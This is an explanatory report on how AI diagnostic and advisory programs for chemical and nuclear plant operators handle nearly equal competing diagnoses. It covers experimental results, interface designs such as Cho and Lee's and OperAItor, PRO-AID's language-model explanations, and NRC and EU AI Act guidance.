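Here a_i is an action, h_j is a possible state or outcome, ε is the readings so far, and U is the value of that outcome after that action, with costs counted as negative. Suppose, with invented percentages, that one action left a 1 percent chance of an explosion and another left a 3 percent chance. Their expected costs would be $10,000 and $30,000, so the adviser would recommend the first.

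Working in intervals also makes the advice coarse. In one scenario, the diagram recommends a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic meters an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for good results), narrows this to 5.6. The adviser shows the exact number only if it lies inside the recommended interval, and otherwise shows the interval.

### Detecting a fault from readings that conflict

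Unlike a classifier, this adviser first looks for readings that do not belong together. Under automatic control, the nitrogen flow normally stays between 3.9 and 4 cubic meters an hour, so a much lower flow conflicts with a control switch set to "automatic". The adviser measures the conflict as

$$\text{conf}(\epsilon) = \log \frac{P(\epsilon_1)\,P(\epsilon_2)\cdots P(\epsilon_n)}{P(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \ldots, \epsilon_n)}$$

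The top line is how often the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom line is how often they would occur together according to the model. A positive result signals a conflict.

In an invented example, control is automatic 95 percent of the time and the flow is low 4 percent of the time. If the two were independent, they would occur together 3.8 percent of the time, but the model gives this combination a probability of only 1 percent. The ratio is 3.8 and its natural logarithm is about 1.3, so there is a conflict. The adviser then adds a possible fault to the evidence. If a controller failure has a prior probability of 1 percent, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 percent to all three occurring together, the ratio drops to about 0.04 and its logarithm to about −3.2. The fault resolves the conflict, so the adviser reports it.

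However, more than one fault might explain the same conflict. In the second scenario, the primary nitrogen supply has failed, but the adviser cannot tell at first whether the fault is in the supply or the automatic controller. It assumes that the controller has failed and checks again after ten seconds. Since the flow still does not match its setting, the adviser changes its diagnosis to a supply failure and recommends the backup. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the adviser also recommends lowering the pump power to slow the fall in pressure.

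When two explanations are almost equally probable, the adviser chooses one, monitors the result and corrects itself. This works when a wrong first choice does little harm and becomes apparent within seconds. It would work poorly for two faults whose treatments are hard to undo.

### What the experiment found

Most of the 48 volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering, and none were working control-room operators. All had on-screen procedures for every alarm, and 25 of them also had a box with the adviser's recommendations. Everyone faced the same three scenarios:

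1. The automatic pressure control fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The primary nitrogen supply fails, and the operator has to switch to the backup and manage the pump in the meantime.
3. A temperature controller in the heat recovery section fails and manual adjustment does not help. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating until the repair is done.

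| Scenario | Measure | Without adviser | With adviser | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First action | 276 s | 107 s | <0.01 |
| 1 | Corrective adjustment | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| 2 | First action | 267 s | 63 s | <0.01 |
| 2 | Corrective adjustment | 361 s | 155 s | <0.01 |
| 3 | First action | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| 3 | Corrective adjustment | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

*Average times for 21 people in each group.*

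With the adviser, people took their first action about three minutes sooner in the first two scenarios. The group with the adviser got better grades for overall performance in those scenarios, but not in the third. These grades also measure speed, because they depended on how quickly each person recovered from the alarm compared with other participants.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) examines further data from the same experiment. The two groups recovered the plant almost equally well, and the consequences were about equally serious. Each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes, which may have given the slower group time to catch up. A three-minute difference could matter much more in an event with a short trip margin time.

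The adviser did not clearly reduce workload, although Mietkiewicz and colleagues say it did. On a standard questionnaire, participants with and without the adviser gave similar ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and overall workload. Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser. Smartwatches worn by 31 participants recorded a somewhat lower heart rate in the group with the adviser, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another). Skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly.

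The adviser appears to have reduced situation awareness. The researchers interrupted each scenario three times to ask what participants had noticed, what they planned to do and what they expected to happen. Participants with the adviser scored significantly lower overall, though they did not rate their own awareness lower. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied on the adviser too much, while those who worked through the procedures learned more about the situation. The researchers recommend using the adviser mainly when there is too little time for the normal procedures.

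Over-reliance may not be the whole explanation. Among people with the adviser, Abbas and colleagues found that those who set the controls closer to the recommended values had better awareness scores and recovered faster. People who understood the plant well may have found the advice easier to follow. Eye tracking also showed that some participants looked only at the advice, some only at the procedures and some at both. The article's broader statements are less reliable than its individual measures. It reports better overall performance without the adviser in one place and with it in another, and it concludes that awareness increased although the results show a decrease.

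Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, describe a larger version of the experiment with 92 participants, some of whom had only paper procedures. When people with the adviser tried to follow both its advice and the on-screen procedure, they were sometimes confused because the two seemed to conflict, not because probabilities were close. They then did worse, trusted the adviser less and stopped using it. Many preferred the procedures from the start, and some turned to the adviser only when they realized they were running out of time. A designer who adds recommended actions to a control room therefore has to make clear how they relate to the written procedure.

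The experiment had no group that received a diagnosis without a recommended action, so it cannot show which kind of advice is better. Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a program that helped them identify the right abnormal operating procedure, and their errors and decision times both fell by 25 percent. Students can evidently benefit from either kind of help, but the tasks were too different to compare the gains.

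### Why close candidates may matter less for the action

An adviser of this kind can have a clear recommendation even when the diagnosis is uncertain. In this invented example, event A has a probability of 0.6 and event B 0.4. Treating for A when B is the true event costs 10, treating for B when A is the true event costs 3, and the right treatment costs nothing. The expected costs are

$$\text{treat for A: } 0.4 \times 10 = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{treat for B: } 0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$$

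Treating for B is better, even though B is less probable, and remains better until the probability of A exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77. The program's estimate of 0.6 for A could therefore be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction without changing the recommendation. The operator can choose a treatment without determining whether A is more probable than B.

If a further check settles the question completely, the crew will choose the right treatment and avoid the expected cost of 1.8, so the check is worth making if the delay costs less than that. If each minute of delay costs 0.3, the check must take less than six minutes.

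Most checks leave some doubt, which lowers their value:

| How often the check points to the true event | Expected cost after the check | Highest delay cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| 65% | 1.8 | 0 |

A check that is right 65 percent of the time shifts the probabilities but does not help here. If it points to A, the probability of A rises only to about 0.74, and treating for B is still better. A check that is right less than about 69 percent of the time cannot change the decision, whatever its result. A display that prompts operators to make checks could use this calculation to leave out those that would only take up time.

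Sometimes one safe action suits both events. If that action leads to a loss of 1 whichever event is true, it is better than treating for either, and the crew does not need to choose between the diagnoses yet. A perfect check beforehand is then worthwhile only if the delay adds a loss of at most 1. If the safe action leads to no loss, the crew should take it at once and investigate afterward. Symptom-based procedures apply the same idea to emergencies. In the formaldehyde plant, lowering the pump power would probably slow the fall in pressure whether the controller or the nitrogen supply had failed. This would only give the crew more time, since the faulty part would still need attention.

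### Disputed costs and hidden rivals

The quality of the recommendation depends on the costs assigned to each outcome, and people may disagree about these. In the example, the advice changes to treating for A if the cost of missing B is set below 4.5 instead of at 10. A plant manager, an operator and a regulator could easily differ by that much over how to weigh a damaged pump against lost production or a small risk of injury. Even a seemingly precise figure, such as $1 million for a tank explosion, does not settle how much to count for the people nearby. Designers have to set these values in advance, and an operator who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which value determined it.

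The model is also hard to build. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found it infeasible to model the whole formaldehyde process, so they built a smaller model for the third scenario only. They warn that a more general model might give more generic advice. A nuclear plant with dozens of abnormal procedures would need many more estimates of what happens when a crew follows each procedure during the wrong event.

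A recommendation can also hide the rival diagnosis or suggest the wrong one. An operator who reads "treat for B" may well conclude that B has happened, although the program gives A a higher probability, and may then misread later signs of A. Over 100 such events, the program would recommend the wrong treatment 60 times. The total loss would be 180, compared with 400 for always treating for A, but operators who judged the program by how often it was right might stop following its recommendations. To avoid this, the display could show that A is more likely but that missing B would cause a greater loss.

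Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a "what if" display that would show the likely consequences of following the advice. Their diagram could supply these, since it already predicts ten minutes ahead. If the display also showed the consequences under each explanation, it would draw attention back to the rival one, as the tables of outcomes seemed to do in the experiments on uncertain categories.

### When advice on actions is wrong

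Wrong advice about an action may do more harm than a wrong diagnosis. Research on degrees of automation, which examines a closely related question, divides work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A program has a higher degree of automation if it takes over a later stage or does more within a stage. A program that recommends an action therefore usually has a higher degree of automation than one that offers a diagnosis.

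In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies on the effects of increasing the degree of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less workload while it worked, but they had less situation awareness and performed worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

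The meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation was most strongly linked to worse performance after a failure where automation moved from interpreting information to choosing actions. On a scale where −1 means that a higher degree always went with worse performance, the six studies that crossed this boundary averaged −0.90, against −0.34 for all studies. This seems to support showing a diagnosis and leaving the action to the operator, although only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a failure. The meta-analysis also counted as failures cases where the program stopped working and people had to do its task by hand, not cases where it gave a wrong recommendation.

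Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute that the trade-off applies to trained operators. They have studied the question in nuclear simulators for years, and their slides in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) list experiments going back to 1997. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies had participants other than students, and these four show little sign of the trade-off. One of the four, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis.

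In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the idea with licensed nuclear crews, who carried out realistic procedures on a full-scope simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a fall. They did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

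Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The program helped crews run test procedures on a pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve in that system that did not close. The program kept working, so it could have helped the crews deal with the valve. The awareness questions were about which readings were important, not what their current values were. The crews' ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real operators.

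Their first objection matters most when two diagnoses are almost equally probable. The crews had a reliable program to help them with a faulty plant, but an operator shown a doubtful diagnosis may also have to cope with wrong advice. The rise in awareness is still the best evidence from licensed operators that automation doesn't have to leave them less informed. The formaldehyde experiment, where awareness dropped, tested students with about an hour of training.

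The disagreement has since widened to include what should count as an automation failure, and Skraaning and Jamieson distinguish a narrow view from a broad one. Mancuso (2025) still describes a trade-off in which less automation supports awareness but demands more mental effort. It cites the work on the formaldehyde plant among its sources for this, so it is not independent support.

A crew given a wrong diagnosis also has another chance to catch the error when it checks the procedure's entry conditions. An operator given only an instruction may skip that check, and Amazu and colleagues saw some participants with the adviser accidentally leave out crucial steps. Listing the entry conditions beside the recommended action could preserve the check, but operators would have more to read before acting.

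## Interfaces of 2026 that show candidates, evidence and time left

A nuclear control-room interface that Cho and Lee presented in July 2026 also keeps a procedure's entry conditions visible, but beside a diagnosis rather than a recommended action. It shows the time remaining before a trip and can list rival diagnoses with their confidence levels. Of the recent designs for plant operators, it deals most directly with a 0.6 to 0.4 split between two diagnoses. Two other programs, OperAItor and PRO-AID, can use a language model to describe a diagnosis and its evidence.

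### From operators' thinking to a list of information

Cho and Lee object that most research on diagnostic programs concentrates on accuracy and treats the output as a single answer. They began with what operators do during an abnormal event. For this they used ATHEANA, an NRC method for analyzing human error, which divides an operator's work into four stages. They matched each stage with likely errors and with information that could prevent them:

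| Stage | Possible errors | Information that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detection | Missing a critical alarm among many, misjudging a faulty sensor | Entry conditions that the plant meets, checks on whether signals are valid |
| Situation assessment | Confusing the cause of the event | Diagnoses and the reasons for them |
| Response planning | Responding late after misjudging the time available | Trip margin time, predicted course of key readings |
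| Response implementation | Omitting a step, operating the wrong control, acting late | Support for following procedures and restoring plant functions |

The interface covers the first two stages and also shows the trip margin time from the third, because operators need to know how urgent an event is while they are still working out its cause.

Cho and Lee used the decision ladder to decide the order in which operators need the information. The ladder is Jens Rasmussen's model of how operators get from an observation to an action under time pressure, and it alternates between what operators know and what they do to learn more. In Cho and Lee's version, an alert prompts the operator to observe the plant. The program then supplies the trip margin time and a diagnosis with reasons. The operator identifies the plant's state, checks the signals and entry conditions, and arrives at a set of candidates.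 The operator then predicts what each candidate would lead to, compares them and chooses a procedure.

Cho and Lee conclude that a display has to support the intermediate steps of diagnosis as well as deliver a result, which is their main argument for showing candidates. They add that the symptoms of abnormal events overlap, so a list of candidates reflects real uncertainty about the plant.

Rasmussen's ladder also has shortcuts, because experienced people who recognize a situation often go straight from an alert to a familiar response. Cho and Lee describe only the full sequence of steps. But in the experiments on uncertain categories, many people reasoned from the leading explanation alone, and the Halden crews mostly stopped testing other explanations once they had entered a procedure. An operator might therefore go straight from the first diagnosis on the screen to its procedure, and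 the screen's layout can make this shortcut easier or harder to take.

### What the operator sees first

When the program detects an abnormal condition, a button lights up at the top of the plant's normal display. The operator selects it to open the diagnostic screen, which has five main panels:

| Panel | Visible at once | Appears on selection |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Procedure number and name of the leading candidate, on yellow | All candidates with confidence levels |
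| Trip margin time | Time left, with a color for the level of risk | Readings that could cause a trip, and their margins |
| Contributing systems | Plant diagram with high, medium and low contributions in red, orange and yellow | Key readings for the chosen system |
| Verification | True-or-false table of entry conditions, and any faulty signals in gray | Current values and the limits for each condition |
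| Details | Whatever the operator selected in another panel | Trend graph for a chosen reading |

Cho and Lee's interface first shows the operator a single diagnosis, although they say in their introduction that it presents candidates rather than one confirmed diagnosis. The other candidates and all the confidence levels stay hidden until the operator selects the yellow panel. As Cho and Lee describe it, that panel would look the same whether the leading candidate had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

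This layout is reasonable if most events have one clear explanation, because a permanent list of improbable alternatives would give operators more to read and little of use. However, operators who do not know that the result is close have no particular reason to open the list. The program could open it automatically whenever the second candidate passes a set probability, or show the confidence level in the yellow panel. Unlike the Chosun program, which displays only a confirmed diagnosis, this design lets operators see the second candidate with one selection.

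### A split of 0.6 to 0.4 on this screen

Suppose a steam generator tube starts to leak, and the program assigns a probability of 0.6 to a charging-system fault and 0.4 to the leak. The example is invented, but an earlier UNIST program once confused these two events.

The operator opens the diagnostic screen and sees the charging fault in the yellow panel, with nine minutes left before a trip. On the plant diagram, the charging system is red and the steam generator is orange. The plant meets four of the five entry conditions for the charging procedure. A button next to the diagnosis opens that procedure, so the operator can reach the wrong instructions with two selections and never learn that a steam generator leak is nearly as probable. The only signs of the leak on the screen are the orange steam generator and the one unmet condition.

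A more cautious operator selects the yellow panel and sees both candidates, at 60 and 40 percent. When the operator selects the leak, the other panels update to match. The plant now meets three of five entry conditions, and one of the two unmet conditions is high radiation in the steam line.

A condition that is equally likely under both faults does not help tell them apart, so an operator could mistake the charging fault's four conditions, against three for the other fault, for further support. The operator also appears to see only one candidate's table at a time and would have to remember the other. Showing the tables side by side would make it easier to find the conditions on which the candidates differ.

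How much an unmet condition counts against a candidate also depends on timing. Suppose that 70 percent of such leaks would have raised the radiation reading above its limit by now, and that the reading stays below the limit in 99 percent of charging faults. If the program has not already taken the radiation reading into account, the new odds of a charging fault against a leak are

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.99}{0.30}\approx 5$$

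The probability of the charging fault rises to about 83 percent. Earlier in the event, when only 10 percent of leaks would have raised the reading that far, the odds are 1.65 to 1, or a probability of 62 percent. The table shows "false" in both cases.

If the operator selects the radiation condition, the trend graph in the details panel may show that the reading has begun to climb, which is evidence for the leak even though the condition is still false. If the graph is flat, the operator can use the trip margin time to decide whether to wait, send someone for a sample or choose a procedure now. With nine minutes left, a sample that takes 20 minutes would arrive too late to help.

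The nine minutes are themselves an estimate. *OperAItor* describes a simple way to calculate such a time, by dividing the distance between a reading x and its limit L by the speed at which the reading is moving toward the limit:

$$\tau = \frac{|L-x|}{|\dot{x}|}$$

A tank level nine points above its limit and falling by one point a minute gives a trip margin time of nine minutes. If the fall speeds up to two points a minute, the time is four and a half minutes. OperAItor's developers caution that this figure is a short-term indicator, not a validated prediction of when a trip will happen. A leak may grow while a charging fault stays constant, so when two candidates are close, a single trip margin time could be too long if the second candidate is the true one. Cho and Lee do not describe a separate time for each candidate.

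A hurried operator may also misread red as a sign of severity, when it marks a large contribution to the diagnosis. Faulty signals appear in gray, which is easy to overlook, even though a faulty sensor may be why the candidates are almost equally probable.

No operators have tested the interface yet. Cho and Lee plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. Until they do, their claims that it lowers cognitive load and supports faster, more accurate judgment are predictions.

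### Evidence against a candidate, and checks to make

Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz at Imperial College London built OperAItor around a simulated plant that makes acetone. Its diagnosis stage can use either fixed rules or a language model. The language model is given the active alarms, the most unusual readings and their trends, the state of the pumps and the estimated times to the limits. It uses these to rank the possible faults, list evidence for and against each one, and suggest checks.

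When two candidates are almost equally probable, the evidence against each may be more useful than the evidence for it, because much of the supporting evidence is likely to fit both. The unmet entry conditions on Cho and Lee's screen serve a similar purpose, but they include only what the procedure's designers chose to list. A language model could also point out readings that fit a candidate poorly but are not entry conditions.

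The researchers compared three ways of ranking faults in 20 simulated scenarios, at the moment when the program first confirmed that something was wrong:

| Method | True fault ranked first | True fault in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

This supports showing more than one candidate early in an event. A screen showing only the leading candidate would have been wrong in two to six scenarios, while a list of three always included a true fault. The test was somewhat lenient, because half of the scenarios had two or three simultaneous faults and finding any one of them counted as success.

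Most of the errors came from faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted hydrogen vent and a pressure gauge that reads too low. The restricted vent lets out less gas, so the pressure rises and the gauge shows it. The faulty gauge makes the control system vent too little, so the true pressure rises but the gauge understates it. In the simulation, the gauge reads 1.2 bar too low in a reactor that normally runs at 3 bar.

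An independent gauge would be a good way to tell the two faults apart. It should agree with the first gauge if the vent is at fault, and read about 1.2 bar higher if the first gauge is. More readings from the first gauge would help much less, because they would all contain the same error. The check also has to leave time for the response. If a trip is nine minutes away and the response takes four, the check can take at most five. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on the costs of treating the wrong fault, as in the calculations for the formaldehyde plant.

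The developers did not evaluate the language model's proposed checks or the evidence it listed, and no people took part. They ran 500 simulations to test actions the program chose by itself, and the fixed rules made the diagnosis in 400 of them. The simulation was also paused while the program decided. When a language model made the diagnosis, a decision took 21 seconds on average in the fastest arrangement. Across all arrangements, the averages ranged from about 8 seconds to almost 7 minutes, much of it spent checking proposed actions. Without intervention, the fastest-moving fault shut down the plant in about 7 minutes, so a slow answer could use up most of the time an operator has.

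### PRO-AID and its explanations

PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, uses physics to find a fault, and a language model only to explain it. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, tested this combination on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. The loop contains a heat exchanger, in which a hot stream warms a cold one. In simplified form, the heat that one stream loses should equal the heat that the other gains:

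$$r = \dot m_h c\,(T_{h,\text{in}}-T_{h,\text{out}}) - \dot m_c c\,(T_{c,\text{out}}-T_{c,\text{in}})$$

Here ṁ is the flow of each stream, c is the heat capacity of sodium and T is temperature. If everything works, the residual r is close to zero. If r is clearly different from zero, one of the sensors is wrong or the heat exchanger is not working normally. One equation cannot show which, so PRO-AID compares several that depend on different sensors.

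In the test, staff added 10°C to the output of one thermocouple. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero. The altered thermocouple was the only one whose reading was used in all five equations. Two flow values were also used in all five, but PRO-AID presumably ruled them out because another equation still balanced. PRO-AID correctly diagnosed the fault, which was the only one on its list that matched the pattern.

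GPT-4 then answered questions about the result, using information that another program had selected from PRO-AID and the sensor data. When asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 replied that they would have produced a different pattern of residuals. That is true, but an operator choosing between two faults would need to know which residual distinguished them. In another answer, GPT-4 described a healthy thermocouple's readings as increasingly inconsistent and then concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was right, but a reader who checked only whether the answer sounded reasonable might not notice that part of the evidence pointed the other way.

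The demonstration involved a single fault with a unique pattern, so there were no close candidates. They could still arise in practice. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, PRO-AID can give a probability for each of several faults. Dave and colleagues report no test of the explanations with operators.

Licensed operators tried an earlier display that used PRO-AID without a language model. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes two studies with a total of three crews in a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. The display highlighted the suspected component in yellow-green on a piping diagram and suggested what to do about it. In the first study, in 2016, two crews of three dealt with a failed temperature controller using three setups: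 their plant's existing analog board, a digital board, and a digital board with the support system.

The researchers wanted to know whether the system could help in abnormal events and whether operators would accept it. Each crew faced essentially the same fault on all three boards, so it could have recognized the cause on later runs regardless of the display. The fault also had a single cause, and crews did not have to choose between two almost equally probable diagnoses. In the second study, PRO-AID diagnosed faults in real time. Ulrich and colleagues discuss cognitive tunneling, in which attention narrows to one thing at the expense of others, among that study's results. Highlighting a component could cause this if it draws operators away from a rival explanation.

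### Why a fluent explanation may not improve decisions

An explanation can make people more likely to accept advice without helping them see when it is wrong, as in the study of physicians reading X-rays. Kim, who studied language models placed above diagnostic tools, cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

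For close candidates, this kind of persuasion brings almost no benefit. Suppose that the leading candidate is right with probability p, that an operator who rejects it chooses the other one, and that an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount δ. The change in accuracy is

$$p\,\delta-(1-p)\,\delta=\delta\,(2p-1)$$

If acceptance rises by 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by eight points when p is 0.9, but by only two when p is 0.6. If the program is overconfident and reports 0.6 when p is really 0.5, accuracy does not change.

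The language model may itself adopt a wrong diagnosis. Kim tested language models on five sets of diagnostic data, three from bearings, one from a simulated chemical plant and one from equipment for making computer chips. In all five, the models changed some initially correct answers when given a conflicting diagnosis from outside. A model that explains a classifier's output could likewise produce an explanation that supports the classifier's mistake.

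Kim also gave the models each case twice, because their answers can change even when the prompt and settings are identical. If this happened with two almost equally probable faults, their order on the screen could reverse although nothing in the plant had changed, and an operator might think the new order reflected new evidence.

In Kim's tests on the chemical plant data, having the models reason for longer did not clearly solve the problem of combining their own judgment with the tool's. On one set of bearing data, however, models were less likely to give in to wrong advice when they received measurements selected and presented for the particular faults in question. An explanation for operators could similarly focus on the few readings that should differ between A and B, and state what each candidate predicts. Operators could then compare those predictions with the instruments, as the students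 in the vehicle experiment compared the program's graph with the map.

### What official guidance covers

NRC staff judge control-room displays against the guidelines in NUREG-0700. The current revision, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), was published in January. Its section on automation covers diagnostic programs but is not listed among the sections that received specific updates, so the guidance on these programs seems largely unchanged since 2020.

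*Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, by Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, lists the headings in the guidelines' automation section as of 2020. They include displays, alerts, levels of automation and computerized operator support systems, a category that includes diagnostic programs. None of the headings concerns competing diagnoses. AIDAA's designers drew on these guidelines in deciding that a support system should show its reasoning. The panels for contributing systems and entry conditions on Cho and Lee's screen have the same purpose.

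The 2020 revision of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* is not binding, and reviewers may accept a design that departs from a criterion. For new kinds of display that the detailed guidelines do not describe, reviewers can use a set of general principles. The revision leaves some questions to case-by-case review because there was too little evidence to write a detailed guideline. Reviewers could assess a display of close candidates using the general principles or case by case.

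Higgins and colleagues found similar gaps in the guidance for adaptive automation, which takes over more or less of the work as conditions such as the operator's workload change. The guidance was sufficient for reviewing how operators monitor such a system and detect its failures, but not what should trigger a change in how much work it does. An interface that showed its list of candidates only when their probabilities were close would raise a similar question about how close they must be.

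The NRC is also studying how people work with automation and AI. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues examine how the level of automation and task demands affect workload, performance and trust in simulated plant operations. The NRC's 2026 conference session *Me, Myself, and AI* included speakers from Idaho National Laboratory, the Halden project and the reactor company Westinghouse, but neither the study nor the session sets a rule for displaying probabilities.

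Research at Idaho suggests that such a rule would be premature. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers to identify what affects people's trust in language models at nuclear plants. They conclude that adding confidence levels to an existing interface would require extensive research with users. They have begun experiments on color coding that also record eye movements and compare university students with laboratory employees. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes measuring misuse and disuse of language models with signal detection theory, the method used in the vehicle experiment.

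Smith, Roth and colleagues (2025) wrote *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* for designers of decision-support tools at the US Federal Aviation Administration, including tools that help technicians diagnose faults. The group includes Emilie Roth, who studied nuclear crews in simulated emergencies, and Nadine Sarter, who tested the icing display with pilots.

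Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard it, and remain aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely on the output too much. The article mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as a diagnostic program does.

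Only some diagnostic programs would count as high-risk. The act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply, so a program in a nuclear plant could qualify. But a program that only advises the crew may not be a safety component. The same entry does not include chemical plants, although other parts of the act may apply to AI built into machinery or pressure equipment. The requirements for the listed uses were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the date depends on that amendment.

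Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention competing diagnoses or specify whether operators must see the probability of each. The act requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. But an operator could not tell from a figure such as 98 percent for all events how often the program is right when its two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.
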